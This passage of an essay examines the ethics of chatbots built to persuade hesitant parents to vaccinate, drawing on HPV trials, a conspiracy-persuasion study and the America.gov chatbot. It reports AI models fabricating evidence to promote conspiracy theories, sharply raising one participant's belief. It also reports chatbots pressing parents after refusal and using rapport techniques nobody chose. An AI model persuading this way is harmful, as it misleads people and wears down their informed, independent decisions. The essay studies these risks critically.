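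Protecting other people justifies the agency's aim of persuading parents to vaccinate, and where the danger is serious it may justify measures stronger than persuasion, but it doesn't settle how the agency should persuade them. Lying to a father to protect a neighbour's baby is still deceptive, even though it isn't paternalistic. A chatbot can also crowd out a parent's own thinking, regardless of who benefits. If the agency's real reason is to protect other people, it should include that reason in the chatbot's replies so that parents can weigh it, rather than discussing only their own child.

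### Persistence after refusal

Allen and colleagues distinguish between persuading someone before a decision and pressing them after it. Before a decision, explaining the risks, answering concerns and encouraging second thoughts are part of ordinary consent. Once a competent adult has made an informed choice, doctors typically don't push them to reconsider, though the subject comes up again if the patient asks or circumstances change. Allen and colleagues draw this distinction while discussing young patients who refuse treatment, so extending it to parents is an inference. Doctors may have somewhat more reason to return to the subject with a parent, because the child's interests are at stake.

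The distinction matters more with chatbots because software, unlike an appointment, can go on prompting indefinitely. Allen and colleagues fear this could wear people down "through persistence rather than reason", and think it would probably amount to coercion. That seems too strong, since they define coercion as threats or force and a parent can usually close the page, though pressure can be wrong without being coercive. Mitchell and Douglas think arguing too late is even more disrespectful than arguing too early, because it implies that the person has already chosen badly.

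The persistent HPV chatbot in the review by Passanante and colleagues kept recommending vaccination whether the parent resisted or disengaged. But a parent who says "I've heard it isn't safe" has raised an objection that deserves an answer, while one who has stopped replying may be trying to leave the conversation. A language model can produce a new argument every time, so the same protocol could put much more pressure on parents today.

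Fleisje describes a recorded conversation at a Norwegian hospital in which a doctor's persistence gets a patient's agreement without changing his mind. The patient, who needs a kidney stone operation, wants a general anaesthetic because he dreads the needle for a spinal block and does not want to be awake. The doctor asks about his fears and argues for the spinal block. He asks again about the general anaesthetic, she argues again, and he hesitantly consents to the spinal block. Fleisje calls this "persuading", and reserves "convincing" for cases where the patient comes to prefer the treatment. Fleisje considers persuading paternalistic because the doctor refuses to accept the patient's preference as decisive.

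When a trial of vaccine persuasion measures only intention to vaccinate, its results can't show whether a parent who moves from 20 to 45 out of 100 has come to see the vaccine differently or has just run out of counterarguments.

Raising vaccination again after a parent has refused can still respect their decision if circumstances have changed, such as when measles breaks out nearby a year later. Sending a fourth reminder in a month with nothing new to report does not respect that decision.

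### Koralus on scale and central control

A single chatbot could talk to most of a country's parents, whereas a pushy doctor affects only one practice. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) worries that large-scale AI-driven nudging could "invisibly shape the collective mind". He is writing about AI that helps people make decisions in general, not about vaccines.

Koralus starts with how societies learn. In science and in markets, many people try things, notice what happens and adjust, without a central planner dictating their conclusions. A nudge, however well meant, relies on somebody's model of how the world currently works. If most people decide through systems that share one model, fewer of them will test it against experience, and its errors will last longer. Koralus thinks personalisation makes this worse by removing the shared experience that public debate needs.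 Everyone can see a warning label on a soft drink and complain about it, but if a system steers each person differently, they have no shared example to discuss.

The history of vaccines gives this argument some support. In 1999, the manufacturer of RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States, withdrew it because of reports of bowel obstruction in recently vaccinated babies. A national chatbot that dismissed such reports as myths could have delayed the discovery of this risk.

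*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that the distance between state and citizen makes state paternalism less objectionable, in one respect, than paternalism between individuals. General laws carry less risk of stigmatising people, partly because they don't distinguish so finely between them. A chatbot that responds to a parent's own stated fears has much less of that distance than a leaflet does.

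Koralus's objection is mostly about a possible future, since no vaccine chatbot has anything like the reach he describes. An agency could make its chatbot more accountable by publishing its instructions and letting outsiders examine sample conversations. Vaccine rumours also spread without central control, and Koralus acknowledges that decentralisation does not guarantee truth-seeking.

### Socratic and autonomy-supporting chatbots

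Koralus proposes an AI system that would work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions before settling on a view but does not try to win them over. The goal is "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning), which a person reaches when they would still hold their judgement after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Tutor and student can both reach this equilibrium and still disagree. A chatbot of this kind might ask Paul how he would explain his choice to his daughter if she later developed cancer, and then accept his answer.

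Koralus cites the DebunkBot experiment as an early sign that such tutors are possible. The example is odd because the researchers told DebunkBot which belief to argue people out of, and a tutor would have no such instruction. Another difficulty is who decides which questions are appropriate. Koralus would let users draw on the communities of truth-seekers they want to join, but a hesitant parent could join one that asks only about vaccine injuries.

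Other writers have proposed similar designs for different purposes. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes SocrAI, an assistant that would press users for better moral arguments without telling them the right answer. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, which is about recommender systems, argues that a chatbot should ask more searching questions because dialogue alone doesn't make people reflect. Radboud University reports that Başar designed chatbots, modelled on motivational interviewing, for people who want help with matters such as quitting smoking.

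Whether these chatbots would still count as persuasive depends on the definition of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues include any output likely to change what people believe or do, so all of them would probably qualify. Brown treats persuasion as directional, so a chatbot would qualify if its designers chose its questions to produce a particular answer. SocrAI would not be directional, at least in principle. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a later proposal to judge such an assistant's outputs, called "Socratic nudges", by whether users argue better. That standard favours no conclusion about vaccines.

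Motivational interviewing is more clearly directional, since the counsellor hopes to draw out reasons for a particular change. This is easy to defend with smokers who already want to quit. But many hesitant parents don't want to become less hesitant, and a chatbot that asks them only about the benefits of vaccinating is steering them, however gently.

One way to test a supposedly Socratic vaccine chatbot would be to give it to parents who are keen on vaccination. It should ask them hard questions too, including some about side effects, and a few parents might become less certain. A health agency that judged the chatbot by vaccination rates would be tempted to remove whichever questions led to refusals. After enough revisions, it would again have a chatbot that persuades, now by asking questions.

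## What trials and transcripts show about AI vaccine dialogues

Two large trials on the HPV vaccine compared a persuasive chatbot with the written material that health agencies already give to parents. Both made people more willing to vaccinate, by about the same amount. This weakens the ethical case for the chatbot as well as the practical one, because an ethically questionable method is harder to defend when ordinary written material works about as well.

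### Two trials against written material

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* studied 7,368 Americans who either had an eligible, unvaccinated child or had no children yet, and who rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with the persuasive chatbot raised their intention by 9.73 points for sons and 7.72 for daughters. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised it by 8.04 and 5.51 points. The differences between chatbot and brochure were not statistically significant, though the chatbot could still have an advantage of a few points.

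Conversation may move some people much further than these averages. Shifts of more than 30 points were more common with the chatbot than with the brochure, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be tested again.

About 12 percent of people assigned to the persuasive chat dropped out, compared with 14 percent of those assigned to the brochure and 5 percent of those assigned to the unrelated chat. The results held when the researchers assumed that dropouts' intentions had not changed. Some people may have left because they were bored, but leaving was also the easiest way to refuse persuasion, and a change in intention score does not measure why people left.

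*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-country trial in which parents had read that AI is "neutral". The researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents to receive no message, read government material about the vaccine, or chat with GPT-4o in either its default style or a shorter, more conversational one. Parents spent at least three minutes reading or chatting.

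Immediately afterwards, the government material had raised intention by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 930 parents from the same trial, estimates that the chatbots raised intention by 7.1 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. These parents had started at an average of 28.

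After 45 days, only the government material still had an effect. Parents in all the groups were no more likely to say that their child had had the vaccine than parents who had received no message. The earlier analysis also found no increase in clicks on a link for pharmacy vaccination appointments.

The trial may overstate how well the written material works, because parents at home might not spend three minutes on a government web page. Neil Sehgal leaves that question open in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), a news article from the researchers' university. His co-authors also suggest that 45 days may have been too short for parents to act, and that cost, time and access to a doctor may have stopped some who were willing.

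One trial did find a difference in parents' behavior. According to *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 7.1 percent of Chinese schoolgirls received or booked the vaccine when their parents had a chatbot to consult, compared with 1.8 percent under the usual health promotion. Of the parents with the chatbot, 49.1 percent consulted a health professional, compared with 17.6 percent of the others. Parents could question the chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks, so the objection to unrequested argument has less force against it. But the researchers did not compare it with a good leaflet, and the outcome included appointments that parents had not yet kept.

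### The argument from necessity

A defender of persuasive chatbots could admit that arguing for one side is somewhat disrespectful but reply that children will go unprotected if agencies use only gentler methods. The two HPV trials weaken this argument. A leaflet can't flatter a parent, answer each doubt with another argument, or record what she says. Critics can also read the same text she did.

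The leaflet may not be balanced, however. Rebecca Brown directed much of her criticism of "sneaky" persuasion at leaflets, and the government's may also have selected facts to encourage vaccination. None of these trials compared a chatbot told to persuade with one told to give a balanced picture, which is the comparison most relevant to the ethical dispute. If both raised intentions to vaccinate equally, the instruction to persuade would be unnecessary. If the persuasive chatbot raised them more, its defenders would have to explain why the extra vaccinations justified leaving parents with a less complete picture.

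Some evidence suggests that conversation can achieve more than fixed text. The Center for Global Development describes a Facebook experiment with people in Kenya and Nigeria who had not yet been vaccinated against COVID-19. A scripted chatbot that addressed their concerns did better than one that delivered standard public-service messages. The HPV trials also used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. A newer model might do better than the brochure, but parents might also find it harder to argue with.

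The necessity argument would be strongest for people ordinary health information doesn't reach. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, a study of 743 vaccine sceptics, ChatGPT reduced intentions to refuse COVID-19 vaccines somewhat more than a fact sheet did. But it had little effect on people who mistrusted institutions, and the reduction was smaller after a month. These results give a health agency little reason to expect a chatbot to persuade parents who distrust its leaflets.

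### Accurate replies can still be one-sided

The chatbots in the HPV trials rarely made false claims. In the October 2025 trial, a separate AI model with web search checked all 15,559 claims and found about 60 of them (0.4 percent) medically inaccurate. In the three-country trial, a clinician reviewed 50 replies and judged all of them accurate and clinically appropriate. But those 50 came from replies that another model had rated highly for evidence-based information, so the review provides little evidence about replies that relied on reassurance or appeals to family values.

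Accuracy in a trial may not carry over to ordinary use. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a February 2025 audit of five public chatbots. The auditors asked about vaccines and four other topics and found about half of the answers inaccurate or incomplete. The chatbots are now out of date, and the audit covered much more than one well-studied vaccine. It still shows that results can look very different when reviewers judge completeness as well as accuracy.

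The checks in the trials are good evidence against the charge that vaccine chatbots lie to parents, at least for these models and this vaccine. They don't address the charge of one-sidedness, because a reviewer who checked each sentence separately would give a perfect score to the hypothetical reply that left out fainting.

To test for omissions, reviewers could start by listing the facts that a parent with a particular question needs, before reading any of the chatbot's replies. For a question about safety, the list might include fainting, a sore arm and the rate of severe allergic reactions. The reviewers could then count how often the chatbot mentioned each one. Agreeing on the list would be harder than checking a claim against a source, but doctors already judge which facts a patient needs when they seek consent.

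### Whether facts do the persuading

Defenders believe that people change their minds because the chatbot gives them good reasons. A preprint by Boissin, Costello and Alonso offers some support. They had an AI model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief unsupported by evidence. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert, and they varied whether the model used a human-like tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions, and the team concluded that the messages themselves were persuasive.

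If the result holds for vaccines, an agency would gain little by passing its chatbot off as a nurse, which removes one excuse for deception. But Boissin and colleagues varied only identity and tone, so they did not test the effect of disclosing an aim to persuade.

People can also find false messages compelling. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The table shows how belief changed in three of the experiments, in points out of 100, and how many of the model's checked claims were false when it argued for the theory.

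| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence. A large change of mind after a conversation full of apparent facts is therefore poor evidence that someone has reasoned well. This undermines part of the case for DebunkBot, whose designers took lasting changes in belief as a sign of serious thought.

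Instructing the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and did not significantly change how well it debunked them. A health agency therefore has no obvious reason to leave out such an instruction. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for anyone who thinks accuracy is enough. Even when told to be truthful, the model used mostly true claims to move people towards theories that were nearly all false. The few remaining false claims may explain some of the effect, but the selection of true claims probably explains some of it too, as we would expect from Rebecca Brown's argument.

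These experiments concern conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. Costello and colleagues also chose undecided people, so the results may not apply to a parent who has firmly refused a vaccine.

In the three-country HPV trial, parents ended up more willing to vaccinate when the chatbot referred more to trusted experts or to protecting the community, and less willing when it focused more on evidence and safety. This complicates the idea that evidence is what persuades parents, but it is only a correlation. Parents who were already reluctant probably asked more about safety, and the chatbot responded to what they asked.

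### Whether people would accept the influence afterwards

Parents in the three-country trial rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the government material, though no more useful or relatable. These ratings are more relevant to the ethical argument than a rise from 28 to 38 on an intention scale, which does not measure whether a parent felt respected. But a person can find a conversation warm without knowing what the chatbot left out.

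The conspiracy experiments are a good reason for caution about such ratings, because people may find a misleading conversation more pleasant than a respectful correction. People rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one, though they thought it about equally unbiased in both cases. The difference may be partly because the promoting model agreed with a suspicion they already had, while the debunking model challenged it.

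In the three-country trial, the chatbots' effect had disappeared by the first follow-up at 15 days, while the government material's effect persisted. Parents may have agreed in the moment because they had run out of objections, like the Norwegian patient who accepted a spinal block without coming to prefer it. Or they may have simply forgotten what the chatbot said. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and even a lasting change would not show that parents approved of how they were persuaded.

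Blumenthal-Barby asked whether people would object if they knew how someone was influencing them, a question researchers could put to people directly. After the conspiracy experiments, the team told participants when the model had misled them and used a second conversation to correct the false claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief then fell 19.2 points, ending below its starting level.

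A vaccine trial could end in a similar way. Researchers would show parents the chatbot's instruction to persuade and any important facts it had omitted, then ask whether they still intended to vaccinate and whether they objected to how it had argued. If a mother kept her new intention and did not object, that would be good evidence for the defence. If she kept the intention but resented the method, the chatbot would have wronged her even though it had helped her child.

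### What happened in the DebunkBot conversations

Researchers can learn things from transcripts that average scores miss. Wardle and colleagues read the published DebunkBot conversations, in which the model produced about 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph instruction. They found that it often used motivational interviewing techniques: open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries. The instruction did not mention counselling techniques, and it is unclear why the model used them so consistently.

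An AI model rated the HPV conversations and detected many of the same techniques, with summaries the main exception. Reflective listening may help a parent explain what worries her. But counsellors who use it are trained and their clients have come for help, while these participants had agreed to a survey. Affirmation also builds rapport, and El-Sayed and colleagues consider building rapport somewhat risky in itself. If a chatbot can use techniques like these without anyone choosing them, a developer who publishes only its instructions has not disclosed how it persuades.

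The conversations were also lopsided. In the HPV trial, the chatbots wrote an average of 623 words and the parents 67. A parent may learn a lot from such an exchange, but she has little room to develop a view of her own.

Some DebunkBot participants became angry. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," one wrote. Others thought the chatbot was naive. One complained, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," which could mean that the person found the argument pointless or felt outmatched.

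Average results can conceal reactions like these. Wardle and colleagues worry that the experience may have strengthened some people's beliefs or made them distrust AI in general, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how often corrections backfire. The transcripts can't show whether this happened, because a person who replies angrily may still think the conversation over later, and one who politely agrees may only want to finish the survey. The conversations were about conspiracy theories, so it is also unknown how often hesitant parents would react this way.

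These dialogues can also put people's privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and families, and researchers often publish full transcripts so that others can check their work. The DebunkBot team redacted personal information, but Wardle and colleagues say this is not standard practice, and details in a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. A mother discussing the HPV vaccine might mention her daughter's relationships or her own abnormal smear test. A health agency that ran the chatbot could also end up with a record of which parents doubt its advice.

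### America.gov and control of the source

Most trials assume that whoever writes the instructions wants parents to have sound information. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, is a useful test of that assumption, although there is no evidence that its developers told it to persuade anyone about vaccines. Gounder, a doctor who reports for CBS News, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics the day after the launch or shortly before, and it got some right and some wrong. On launch day, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that AI might contradict anyone who tells people they need a vaccine to protect their grandmother.

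The Trump administration's chatbot, America.gov, contradicted the president in at least one answer about vaccines. Donald Trump had claimed that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot correctly denied this, explaining that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

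Other answers changed within hours. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), the chatbot stopped answering questions about the 2020 election while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon, and answered such questions again by the evening. The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. These changes concerned politics and prices, but a parent would also have little way of knowing if an answer about measles had changed overnight.

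A chatbot can also mislead people by accurately summarising an official source that is wrong. Under Kennedy, the CDC misrepresented the research by revising its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Someone who checked a chatbot's answer only against that page would mark the same error as correct.

Journalists can expose wrong or unstable answers with a few questions, but they can't show how parents respond to those answers or how many notice the problems. A wider problem is whether parents can trust the source. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026), the journalist Karen Brown reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are creating their own information. The brochure that matched the chatbot in the October 2025 trial also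 came from the CDC, so an agency that gives parents a leaflet instead of a chatbot still has to show them why they should trust the leaflet's author.
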